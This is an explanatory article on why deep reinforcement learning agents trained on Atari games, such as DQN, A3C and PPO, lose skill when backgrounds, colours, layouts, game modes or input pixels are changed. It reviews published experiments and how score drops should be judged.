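# Why Deep Q-Network Agents Fail on Slightly Changed Atari Games and Perturbed Pixels

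## How a trained Atari agent chooses an action, and how it is tested on changed games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Video games suit it well because the score serves as the reward. Most of the research covered here uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. Researchers run these games on ordinary computers through a program called the Arcade Learning Environment.

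Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image and the score alone. Using the same design and settings for all seven games, it beat every earlier learning method on six of them and a human expert on three. A larger version in 2015 reached human-level scores on many more games. Small specialised agents like these are still hard to beat at the games they trained on. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a contest between vision-language models and agents trained with PPO, a later learning algorithm, in which the PPO agents rank first on 14 of 16 Atari games.

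Those scores come from the same games the agents trained on. When researchers move the paddle in Breakout by a few pixels, draw a rectangle in the background, make a game easier or change the image too slightly for anyone to see, the scores often collapse. Following an agent through a single decision helps show how this can happen.

### One decision

An Atari game draws a picture of 210 by 160 pixels, in up to 128 colours, sixty times a second. This is more than the network needs, so a short program reduces it first. In the version used in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the program keeps only the brightness of each pixel, shrinks the picture to 84 by 84, and rescales the brightness values to run from 0 to 1. One still picture cannot show which way a ball is moving, so the program stacks the last four, which gives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224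 numbers.

The network receives only these numbers, with no labels to show which ones make up a paddle. The ball in Pong accounts for only a few of them. Swapping one colour for another of equal brightness doesn't change the input, but a change in brightness too slight for any player to care about does.

The numbers pass through layers of filters that respond to patterns in small patches of the picture, then through a layer that combines those responses, and finally to one output for each available action. Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards discounted. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, usually holds it for four frames, and then decides again. This rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes is called its policy.

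Only the order of the Q-values affects which action the agent chooses. In an invented example from Pong, the Q-values are 2.10 for moving up, 2.08 for staying put and 1.95 for moving down, so the agent moves up. Adding 5 to all three values, or multiplying them by ten, would not change that. But lowering the first value by 0.03, less than 2 percent, would make the agent stay put. A small error in one value can therefore change the action, while a network whose values are all far off can still play perfectly if the best action always has the highest value.

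By the network's estimate, one such mistake lowers the expected return by only 0.02, because a Q-value assumes the best play from the next step onward. But if the same shift recurs at every step, as it may when a shape that stays on the screen causes it, the paddle stays still and misses the ball.

### What training covers

No one has a list of correct Q-values, so DQN makes its own targets. After taking action *a* in state *s*, the agent receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*. The target for Q(*s*, *a*) is

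$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s', a')$$

Here γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Q<sub>old</sub> is a slightly older copy of the network, kept fixed for a while so that the target does not shift with every update. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between *y* and the current estimate. Suppose the agent in Pong moves up, nobody scores, and the best Q-value in the next state is 2.20. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 2.20 = 2.178, so training raises the estimate for moving up slightly above its current 2.10.

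The states in this formula come from the agent's own play. The 2013 version kept its most recent million frames in a memory and learned from random samples of them. It began with entirely random moves and shifted over the first million frames to playing its best-looking action nine times in ten. Mnih and colleagues warned that learning only from the latest play could be unstable, because if the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side come to dominate the training data. The memory reduces this problem by mixing in older behaviour. Learning from its own play also affects how the agent handles changed games, because in all those millions of frames Breakout's paddle sits at one height and the background is black. Training corrects the network's values only on screens like these, so its values for a screen with a raised paddle are a by-product and may or may not be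 sensible.

Many of the experiments on changed games used a different agent, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced. A3C outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of how good the current state is. Training makes an action more likely when its result is better than that estimate. Many copies of the agent play in parallel, and their varied experience serves the same purpose as DQN's replay memory.

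### Why the usual score cannot settle the matter

Researchers who train a network to recognise photographs test it on photographs that were not in its training data. Atari researchers have mostly tested an agent on the same game they trained it on, sometimes with added randomness, such as an emulator that occasionally repeats the previous action.

Two Breakout agents could both score 400 even if one keeps the paddle under the ball, wherever they are, and the other has fitted its moves to the particular arrangements of pixels that appear in standard Breakout. Testing them on the standard game would not reveal the difference, because they would act differently only on screens that never appear in it. Training would not favour the first agent either, since both earn the same reward. The second agent has not learned what most people would mean by "playing Breakout", though it would be a little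 unfair to say it has failed, since its task was to score points in this one game.

To separate the two, researchers test the agent on a variation, a version of the game that differs from the training version in a few specified ways. The test is usually zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training. For example, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN agents for 50 million frames on the default version of a game, then ran each agent for 100 episodes on other versions and averaged the results over five agents.

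### Five kinds of change

The survey mentioned above separates changes of map, which test robustness under fixed rules, from changes of mode, which test adaptation to new rules. The experiments on DQN and related agents need finer categories.

A visual change alters the picture without changing how the game works. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, added a brick-sized rectangle to the background of Breakout. The ball, paddle and bricks behave as before, so the right move is always the same as it would be without the rectangle.

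An agent's learned moves may no longer work when a game's layout or rules change. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) moved the Breakout paddle up by a few pixels, so that a falling ball reaches it slightly sooner, though the idea of the game is the same. Atari's own designers made similar changes by including alternative game modes on many cartridges, such as a Breakout mode that hides the bricks until the ball hits them.

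An agent can also face a new situation when the picture, layout and rules all stay the same. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty and colleagues, 2018) divides the states of a game into those the agent reaches through its own play, those it could reach by playing differently, and unreachable states, which are valid but can't be produced by any sequence of actions from the normal start. A Breakout wall with its top row gone and its bottom row whole would be unreachable, because the ball has to break through the bottom row first.

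A subtler change removes a cue. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position indicates the ball's height. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built a version in which that paddle freezes while the ball travels toward the agent. The ball is still visible, so if the agent now misses it, this suggests the agent had been relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action during training but is not what the task is about.

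Finally, an adversarial perturbation alters the pixel values between the screen and the network, and is deliberately computed to make the policy choose badly. Huang and colleagues perturbed the input of a DQN playing Pong using the fast gradient sign method, a quick one-step calculation. The change was so small that converting the image back to 8-bit form would erase it, yet the DQN missed the ball and lost the point.

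These kinds of change overlap. Freezing the opponent in Pong also changes the picture, and every change reaches the network as different values among its 28,224 input numbers. The kinds differ in how a competent player would have to respond. Such a player could ignore a rectangle in the background but would have to adjust their timing slightly for a raised paddle.

The available tools also limit which changes can be tested. Atari's game code is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs, which is how they freeze the opponent. This method cannot change anything that isn't stored in memory, such as the position of the ladders in *Kangaroo*. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) got around this limit in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch. PPO agents trained on the unmodified versions of 15 of these games scored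 lower on most of the modifications, including some that made the game simpler. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues also caution that a modification can change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes a lower score ambiguous.

### Judging a drop

How much has an agent lost when its score falls? Researchers use four comparisons, and most papers report only some of them.

The obvious comparison is between an agent's score on the changed game and its own score on the original. Delfosse and colleagues base their protocol on this comparison, asking for both scores and the change between them. Sometimes the original score is missing. Kansky and colleagues, for example, list A3C's scores on several Breakout variations but not on standard Breakout, so the size of the drop is unknown. A score can also fall simply because a variation offers fewer points.

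Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of an agent that presses buttons at random from the trained agent's score, measuring the random score separately on the original game and on the variation. Random play can be too low a baseline, however. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, Farebrother and colleagues found that repeating the single best action for the whole game scores 23.0, while a DQN trained for 50 million frames scores 31.4. If an agent's score fell to 20 on a variation as easy as the original, it would still look impressive compared with random play, but it would be doing worse than repeating that one action.

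An agent trained from scratch on the changed game gives an idea of what score is attainable there. Gamrian and Goldberg found that fresh A3C agents consistently pass 300 points in Breakout with the added rectangle, so the rectangle does not make the game hard to learn. The comparison is less useful when the fresh agent also scores poorly. On a Freeway mode with faster and heavier traffic, DQN agents trained there for 50 million frames averaged 4.8, about what repeating one action earns (5.0). DQN barely learned that mode, so a transferred agent's low score on it is weak evidence of poor transfer.

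The last comparison is with human players, which helps to show whether a variation is harder or easier in itself. Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 players online for 15 games. Each player practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation of it for 15 minutes each. The comparison uses the change in each player's score between the two versions, not whether people outscore the agent.

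The four can conflict, for example when a variation slows the ball to a third of its speed in an invented version of Breakout where every game stops after a fixed number of frames.

| Player | Original score | Score with slow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the original | 300 | 90 |
| Random agent | 2 | 2 |
| Agent trained on the slow ball | not tested | 100 |
| People | 30 | 45 |

How well the agent copes with the slow ball depends on what its score is compared with. The score is 70 percent lower than on the original game, which looks like a collapse. It is still 45 times the random agent's score, so much of the agent's skill seems to survive. It is also 90 percent of the score of the agent trained on the slow ball, and by that measure the agent has lost almost nothing. But people scored 50 percent higher with the slow ball than on the original game, so the agent seems to have failed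 to cope with an easier game.

With these numbers, the comparison with the fresh agent is the most accurate. The time limit caps the score of an agent that hardly ever misses, so when the ball moves at a third of the speed, the agent gets about a third as many hits. People lose all their lives long before time runs out, so a slower ball just makes the game easier for them. If the fresh agent had scored 290, the time limit could not explain the drop in score, and the same 90 points would count as a real failure to transfer the skill.

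## When only the picture changes: added shapes, backgrounds and colours

A competent player should play just as well when only the picture changes. Gamrian and Goldberg trained an A3C agent on Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored 302, and then added shapes to the background. They tried a brick-sized rectangle that stayed in one place, a square that jumped between three places every 1,000 steps, green lines of various sizes, and diagonal lines on the left side of the screen.

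Without any training on these changed versions, the agent scored 3 with the rectangle, 2 with the green lines, and 0 with the moving square and the diagonals. Random play earns between 1 and 2 points in Breakout, according to Blüml and colleagues, so the agent had lost almost all its skill.

### How an idle shape can ruin a policy

The cause may lie in how training adjusts the network's weights. Take the layer that combines the filters' responses. Let *x* be a filter's response at one spot on the screen, *w* the weight on that response, and *z* the weighted sum that the layer computes. Training changes *w* in proportion to the gradient of the loss *L*:

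$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, x$$

If the spot is always black and the filter's response *x* there is zero, the gradient is also zero, so *w* keeps its random initial value. This causes no problem while the spot stays black. But a rectangle drawn there makes *x* positive, and the random weight then affects every decision the agent makes.

Where the ball sometimes passes, the weights are not random, because training fitted them to a ball. The edge of a rectangle may activate the same filters as a second ball would. Gamrian and Goldberg did not test which of these happened. They concluded more generally that the network "heavily relies on the images it receives" and has not necessarily learned the game's concepts.

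### Whether more training helps

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on the new task. Gamrian and Goldberg tried four forms of it, from adjusting every layer to freezing the layers of filters and training only the rest. They trained each network on the changed game for 60 million frames. The best took as long to learn as a network starting from scratch, and some took longer. With the rectangle, the fine-tuned agents struggled to pass 200 points and varied a lot between runs, while agents trained from scratch scored more than 300.

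Earlier results on Pong suggest that knowing a game can still help after its picture changes, so an added rectangle may not make knowledge of Breakout useless or harmful. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) trained A3C agents on one version of Pong and then continued on another. Some versions changed only the picture, with a black background, a white background or a fixed pattern of noise. Others rescaled or mirrored it. The researchers expressed the average score over the whole of training as a percentage of a fresh network's, so 100 means that the earlier training made no difference.

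Adjusting only the output layer gave a median of 7 percent, so most of those networks barely learned the new version. Adjusting every layer gave 160 percent. Gamrian and Goldberg's results match these only for networks with frozen layers, although they describe their results as consistent with them. When all the layers could change, earlier training helped in Pong but not in Breakout. Part of the gap may come from how the runs were chosen, since Rusu and colleagues averaged the best 3 of 25 runs with varied settings, while Gamrian and Goldberg averaged three runs. The failure of fine-tuning in these Breakout experiments may therefore not hold for Atari games in general.

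Rusu and colleagues also looked at which parts of a network had to be relearned. Their method freezes the old network and trains a new one beside it, with connections that let the new network use the old one's layers. They measured how strongly the final policy depended on each layer of each network. When the task changed from ordinary Pong to noisy Pong, the new network learned some new low-level filters, probably because the old ones did not work well with the noise. It reused all of the old visual layers when the task changed from noisy Pong to ordinary Pong.

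They also found that an agent trained on ordinary Pong effectively used only one of the eight filters in its first layer. That filter was enough to detect the ball's motion and the paddle's position, but relying on it meant that any change to the picture that disrupted it would disrupt the whole policy.

### Translating the picture back

Fine-tuning alters the policy, so it can't show whether the original policy still worked. Gamrian and Goldberg tested this by keeping the policy's weights fixed and changing its input. A second network, the translator, redraws each frame of the changed game as a frame of standard Breakout and passes it to the agent. For a frame *t*, the agent chooses its action *a* from π(*a* | *G*(*t*)) instead of π(*a* | *t*), where *G* is the translator and π is the original policy.

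The translator had to learn without matching pairs of frames, that is, without seeing the same moment of play both with and without the rectangle. The procedure went as follows:

1. An untrained agent plays both versions of the game, and the researchers save the frames, including 100,000 from the changed version.
2. The translator *G* learns to turn changed frames into standard ones, while a second translator, *F*, learns the reverse. Two further networks learn to tell real frames from translated ones, and the translators learn to fool them.
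3. Fooling those networks is not enough, because *G* could draw a convincing Breakout screen with the ball in the wrong place. Training therefore also pushes *F*(*G*(*t*)) to equal *t*. It is hard to recover the original frame if *G* has moved the ball, so this encourages *G* to leave it where it was.
4. From time to time the trained agent plays the changed game through the current translator. The researchers keep the translator that gives the highest score.

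This restored the agent's score on all four versions:

| Change to Breakout | Score without translator | Score with translator |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

Some bricks were smudged or missing in the translations, and the ball disappeared in some frames. The agent still played about as well as on the standard game, which suggests that it doesn't need to know exactly which bricks are left.

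The policy's weights were the same in both columns, so the agent still had the ability to steer the paddle. It failed earlier, when turning the changed picture into a form the rest of the network could use.

Gamrian and Goldberg call the method zero-shot, but the translator learned from 100,000 frames of the changed game. They also chose the translator by its game score. When they compared two kinds of translator, they had the agent play after every 1,000 training steps, up to 500,000, and reported the highest score. Picking the best of 500 results makes any method look better than it is, though luck alone is unlikely to raise a score from 3 to 300. The score also depends on the kind of translator. The other kind, CycleGAN, reached 360 with the moving square but only 26 with the rectangle.

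A more basic limit is that the translator gives the policy the same kind of picture it trained on. An agent that had only fitted its moves to familiar arrangements of pixels would recover as fully as one that follows the ball. The repair therefore shows where the failure happened, but not whether the surviving skill is general.

Gamrian and Goldberg then tried a harder case, the Nintendo racing game Road Fighter. They trained an agent with A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies learn in step, until it scored over 10,000 on the first level. It scored 0 on each of the other three levels, which have the same rules but different scenery. The road width also changes, so the test is not purely visual. With a translator, the agent scored 5,350 on levels 2 and 3, and 2,050 on level 4.

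Here the translator's mistakes lowered the agent's score. The player earns 1,000 points for collecting each coloured car, but the translator drew these cars in red, like the cars the agent had learned to avoid. Sometimes it left out a car, and the agent crashed into that car. The agent still kept some skills from the first level, such as driving fast and recovering from collisions.

### Changing the whole background

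The shapes in Breakout cover only part of the screen, but Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black pixels in 16 Atari games with videos of driving cars. They trained DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, another relative of A3C, with the videos from the start. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn to ignore a moving background, not whether it can cope with a new one.

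The agents often struggled with video backgrounds. In some games they failed completely, while in others their scores dropped only a little. For four games the researchers also tried a background of random noise that changed in every frame. The agents did best with plain black, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, a maze game, PPO and ACKTR did almost as well with noise as with black but much worse with video. In Beamrider, none of the algorithms learned to play well with noise or video.

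Video may be harder to ignore than noise because it contains edges and moving shapes, as the game does. Video also makes the game harder to see. In greyscale, a grey road can hide a coloured object of the same brightness, so the agents may have lost some points because objects were no longer visible.

A small drop can be misleading too, because the agent may hardly be using the screen. Zhang and colleagues suspected this of some agents and tested the idea on simulated walking and swimming robots by replacing the whole picture with random noise. PPO and A2C learned to move the robots as well as they had with the real picture. Such a policy looks perfectly robust to visual changes because it ignores what is on the screen.

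Agents can also fail on new backgrounds outside Atari. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that vary one visual feature at a time, reports that agents trained on a black background succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts there, but in only 1 percent on a background of noise. In another test, changing the background from black to purple cut the success rate from 95 percent to 1 percent. Purple adds no edges or moving shapes that an agent could mistake for objects, so clutter can't fully explain these failures.

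### What a change of colour does to the input

A new colour affects most Atari agents only through its brightness, or luminance. A common formula for this is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

where *R*, *G* and *B* are the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Pure red (255, 0, 0) has a luminance of 0.299 × 255 = 76.2. A medium green (0, 130, 0) has 0.587 × 130 = 76.3. Both round to 76, so the agent receives the same number for two colours that most people would never confuse.

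In a game with a white ball on a field of this green, the ball would stand out from the field by 179, because white has a luminance of 255. If a researcher painted the field pure red, people would see a very different screen, but the agent's input would stay the same. Painting the ball pure red and leaving the field green would make the ball invisible to the agent, though people could still see it easily.

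Many colour changes fall between these extremes. The object stays visible, but its contrast differs from what the network's filters learned to detect. Blüml and colleagues tested several such changes in a larger study of modified games. The table gives their scores for DQN, PPO and random play. Each score is the average of the middle half of 30 games, which keeps a few unusual games from distorting the result.

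| Change | DQN: original → changed | PPO: original → changed | Random play on changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 1 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 1 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 0 |
| River Raid: objects recoloured | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 1,476 |

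In Breakout, the effect of a colour change depends heavily on which objects change. Painting all the bricks red did no clear harm, which fits with the agent playing well even when the translator smudged the bricks. Painting the paddle and ball red reduced DQN's score to 4 points. Both objects are small, but the agent has to locate them to return the ball.

Unlike the agents, people didn't play worse with the new colours. In the same study, their average score rose from 8 to 10 in Breakout with the red paddle and ball, and from −3 to −1 in Boxing with the red boxer. They were, however, much weaker players than the agents in the original games.

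In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, both agents did worse than random play after the change. They seem to have kept choosing actions consistently, but the wrong ones. DQN's 10 points in Freeway are also fewer than the roughly 23 that repeating one action should still earn, since black cars drive exactly like coloured ones.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) report a second set of results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. Their DQN's score in Breakout fell from 177 to 14 with the red paddle and ball, even though they describe the new paddle as only "a little redder" than the usual one. With red bricks, the score rose to 277. These results are not fully independent confirmation, because both studies took their DQN agents from the same public collection.

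In River Raid, DQN scored 8,987 with the original colours and 221, 241 and 7,043 with three new sets of colours. The rules were the same each time, so the drop in score depended heavily on which colours were used. One would expect this if brightness matters, but it isn't proof. A direct test would recolour the same object twice, once keeping its brightness and once changing it.

The agents also differ in which changes they can tolerate. In Amidar, Blüml and colleagues replaced the player's figure with a paint roller, and DQN's score dropped from 867 to 71. The score of a variant called i-DQN dropped only from 666 to 529. When they turned the enemies into pigs, DQN scored 480 and i-DQN scored 70. A test with only one of these changes would have given the wrong idea of which agent was more robust.

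If the brightness of objects is the problem, removing it from the input should help. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested this by training PPO agents on simplified pictures. Some agents received the objects in their usual shades on a blank background. Others received only a white box in place of each object.

Blanking out the background did not fully protect agents from colour changes. When the cars in Freeway were black, scores fell from 32 to 23 for agents given ordinary pictures and from 33 to 22 for those given pictures without a background. Agents given white boxes marking the objects scored 33 both times. When the paddle and ball in Breakout were red, scores fell from 290 to 52 with ordinary pictures, from 324 to 171 with blank backgrounds, and only from 360 to 349 with white boxes. The boxes came from software made for Atari games that reports where each object is. It finds the ball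 whatever its colour, which the ordinary agents failed to do.

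## When the layout or the rules change: moved paddles, walls and game modes

Raising the paddle in Breakout changes how the game plays, though the screen looks almost the same. Other changes go further and make the old policy a poor one. If the score falls after such a change, the agent may have failed to recognise a situation it could otherwise handle, or the game may require a policy that the agent never had a reason to learn.

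### Moved paddles, walls and extra balls

The raised paddle comes from Kansky and colleagues, who trained A3C on standard Breakout and tested it, with no further training, on four variations:

- The paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- A wall in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- A group of bricks vanishes when the ball hits any of them, then reappears somewhere else.
- There are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in play.

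One version of A3C received only the image. Another also received 34 layers of input marking the shape each pixel belonged to and the position of each part of the paddle. The researchers compared both with their own system, the Schema Network, which received a list of objects instead of an image. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

| Variation | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
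|---|---|---|---|
| Raised paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Moving target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Three balls | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

Scores can be negative because this version of the game deducts points when the player loses a ball. The Schema Network scored 36.33 on standard Breakout, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C "has not learned the causal nature of controlling the paddle with actions", or of controlling the ball with the paddle.

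Another experiment tested whether the agents had learned which bricks earned points. Six colours of brick gave a point and two colours took one away. During training, the bad bricks made up a third of the wall and were placed at random. For the test, the researchers put the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other, so a player who understood the colours would aim for the good side. A3C did not favour either side. The Schema Network's average score was 5.77, compared with 1.55 for A3C with object information and −3.80 for A3C with images alone.

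That doesn't quite show that A3C couldn't distinguish the colours. With bad bricks scattered through the wall, aiming at a particular colour is hard, and a player who just keeps the ball in play still gains two points for every one lost. Training therefore gave A3C little incentive to aim, even if it could tell the colours apart.

### Playing from rules about objects

A Schema Network does not learn which action suits which screen. It learns rules about what happens next, and then works out its actions from them. Each rule, or schema, lists some conditions that must all hold now, possibly including an action, and predicts one fact about the next moment. In logical notation, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

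$$\phi = \alpha_1 \wedge \alpha_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \alpha_H \wedge a \qquad\qquad s' = \phi_1 \vee \phi_2 \vee \dots \vee \phi_Q \vee \Lambda$$

The α's are facts about objects, such as "there is a piece of paddle just below this ball", and *a* is an optional action. The rule φ applies when all of them are true. A fact *s′* holds at the next moment if any rule predicts it, or if it held already and nothing has changed it (Λ). The system learns rules one at a time from recorded play. It accepts a rule only if the rule never makes a false prediction on that data, and it prefers rules with few conditions. To choose its moves, it uses the rules to look ahead for rewards it might reach, picks the soonest, and searches backward for actions that lead there, while trying to avoid penalties.

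The conditions refer to an object's neighbours rather than fixed places on the screen, so a rule that a ball bounces off the paddle still works when the paddle is higher up. If the system has already seen balls bounce off walls, an added wall needs no new rule, and the search finds a different route to the bricks. A3C does not separate how the game works from what to do about it, and its weights hold only a policy fitted to one layout.

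### How much the Breakout comparison shows

A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at the Atari's normal speed, while the A3C agent that Gamrian and Goldberg tested with added shapes had trained on 43 million. Without a standard Breakout score for the agent trained on 200,000 frames, it's unclear whether it played the original game well. If it hadn't learned to return the ball, testing it with a raised paddle reveals little about whether that skill survives the change.

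The A3C scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation far larger than the mean on the raised paddle. The apparent gain there from object information, from 0.60 to 11.10, is well within that spread. On the middle wall, object information made no clear difference.

Kansky and colleagues averaged all five runs of the Schema Network but only the best two of five A3C runs. This choice favours A3C, so it can't explain the Schema Network's lead, but it suggests that A3C's training was unreliable.

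The Schema Network also had an easier job because it received every object already identified, with no errors, in a game with no randomness. The second A3C agent received similar information as extra layers of pixels, which a network still has to learn to use. The game was a custom version of Breakout, not the Atari cartridge, and the famous raised-paddle result is about A3C, not DQN.

In a later study, *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020) built a modified Schema Network and trained it on Breakout. When they added a second ball, it scored about as well as before without further training. They also trained a DQN, but only once and only to compare how fast it learned the standard game. They report no DQN score with two balls. Their system also received the type of object at each pixel as input. It sometimes left bricks standing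 because it could no longer find a path to a reward within the time it looked ahead.

The Breakout variations are reasonable evidence that an agent's rules about objects carry over to new layouts, at least when the agent doesn't have to find the objects itself. They are weak evidence of how badly a fully trained pixel agent fails.

### The modes built into the cartridges

Better evidence comes from the cartridges' own game modes and difficulty switches, which often made a game harder for people who had mastered the default. For years the Arcade Learning Environment allowed only the default settings. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) made the rest available and predicted that they would be a fairly easy test of transfer, because the versions of a game have so much in common.

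Farebrother and colleagues used 13 modes of four games: Freeway, Breakout, Space Invaders and H.E.R.O., in which the player explores a mine. They trained DQN agents on the default mode for 50 million frames. In Freeway, mode m4d0 has normal traffic density but varies the cars' speeds, while m1d0 has heavier traffic.

| Freeway mode | DQN trained on the default | DQN trained on this mode | Best single action, repeated |
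|---|---|---|---|
| m0d0 (default) | 31.4 | 31.4 | 23.0 |
| m4d0 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| m1d0 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

On m4d0 the transferred agent lost about half its score but still earned twice as much as an agent that repeats one action, so some of its skill at dodging cars must have carried over. On m1d0 its training made it worse than a player with no skill. It almost never got the chicken across the road, though holding the joystick up would have earned 5 points.

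In the other three games, too, the transferred agents did worse than agents trained on the mode itself.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents on the other modes at intervals during training. Scores on those modes at first rose along with the score on the default mode, then fell while the agents kept improving on the default. The researchers see this as overfitting, meaning that the networks had become too closely fitted to their training data.

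The single-action scores suggest how this may have happened. In Freeway the player scores only by crossing the whole road, and an agent that always moves up earns 23.0 on the default mode. This crude policy works to some extent in every mode. To get from 23.0 to 31.4, the agent has to learn when to wait, and it learns this from the positions and speeds of the cars in the default mode. In different traffic, the same timing can make the chicken wait for no reason or step in front of a car. While gaining the last 8 points on the default mode, the agent may have lost the simple habit that would have worked in other modes. Stopping the training earlier would help, but the default score doesn't show when to stop.

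The heavier traffic in m1d0 can be learned, even though DQN barely learned the mode when trained on it. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) used Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN that combines several improvements and predicts the whole range of likely returns instead of just the average. It scored 25.8 on m1d0 after training there for 200 million frames. An agent trained with the same algorithm on the default mode mastered its lighter traffic but scored only 0.4 on m1d0.

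### Seventy-two versions of three games

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues tested every single-player version of three games: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. They trained an agent on each version and compared it with the agent trained on the default. The table shows versions that differ from the default in one respect.

| Change | Trained on the default | Trained on the changed game |
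|---|---|---|
| **Space Invaders, default** | 2,168 | 2,168 |
| Player's cannon is wider | 106 | 1,939 |
| Shields move | 427 | 1,656 |
| Enemy bombs zigzag | 1,243 | 2,250 |
| Enemy bombs fall faster | 260 | 1,783 |
| Invaders are invisible | 278 | 838 |
| **Breakout, default** | 265 | 265 |
| Paddle is a quarter narrower | 86 | 156 |
| Player can steer the ball | 212 | 420 |
| Bricks are hidden | 22 | 247 |
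| Timed game | 117 | 72 |
| **Freeway, default** | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| A hit sends the chicken back to the kerb | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Heavier traffic | 0.4 | 25.8 |
| Car speeds vary | 18.3 | 33.3 |

The agents rarely failed completely, and Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues stress how much skill carried over without any training on the new version. But the size of the loss depends little on how large the change looks to a person. The Space Invaders agent lost 95 percent of its score when its cannon was wider, but less than half when the bombs zigzagged.

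Changes also combine in ways that are hard to predict. Moving the shields lowers the score from 2,168 to 427, but if the cannon is already wider, moving them raises the score slightly, from 106 to 132. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues found effects of this kind, which statisticians call interactions, in all three games. They concluded that the versions are distinct tasks, each needing some learning of its own. Some of the interaction probably has a simpler cause, since an agent that has lost nearly all its score to one change can't lose much more to a second.

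They then had the agents trained on each version play every other version. The resulting transfer matrix shows that the default game is often not the best one to learn from, especially when the target differs from it in several ways. Choosing at random among the three best sources for each target gave a median of more than 40 percent of the score of an agent trained on that target, and was better than using the default agent in all three games. Choosing at random among all the sources was worse than using the default agent in Breakout. Identifying the three best sources requires testing every agent on the new version, so these figures show that better sources exist more than how to choose them in advance.

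The scores have weaknesses. The researchers ran each combination of training settings only twice, chose the settings separately for each version, and reported the best three agents. The agents trained on each version were also not close to perfect play. When the default Space Invaders agent trained on its own game for another 10 million frames, with newly chosen settings, its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. A transferred agent that reaches 50 percent of the reference score may therefore score far less than half of what is possible.

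### Failing to recognise, or needing a new policy

The scores of freshly trained agents help explain why a transferred agent fails. With invisible invaders, the transferred agent scores 1,890 points less than on the default game, but a fresh agent also scores 1,330 less, so most of the loss seems to come from the game being harder to learn. With the wider cannon, the transferred agent loses 2,062 points and the fresh agent only 229, so the difficulty of the new game explains very little of the loss.

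This comparison still does not show whether the old policy was unsuitable or the agent failed to recognise where it applied. Answering that requires asking what would happen if the agent kept playing exactly as before but correctly recognised what was on the screen.

In Freeway, one difficulty setting sends the chicken all the way back to the kerb when a car hits it, instead of back one lane. The agent performed just as well under this rule. It rarely gets hit, so the change seldom affects it, and the screen looks the same.

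The wider cannon, by contrast, changes the game very little. It is a larger target, so the player has to dodge a bit earlier, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 95 percent drop in score. In the transfer matrix, the agent trained with the wide cannon earned only about 15 percent of the reference score with the ordinary one, even though dodging bombs should be easier with a narrower cannon. The agents seem to have learned to locate a cannon of one particular shape, and could no longer locate it when the shape changed.

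The results with hidden bricks look similar. Fresh agents scored 247, nearly as much as on standard Breakout, so a player can do well without seeing the wall. Returning the ball only requires seeing the ball and the paddle, and both are still visible. The transferred agent scored 22. The agents discussed earlier coped with red or smudged bricks, but an agent would normally see a screen with no bricks only after clearing the whole wall.

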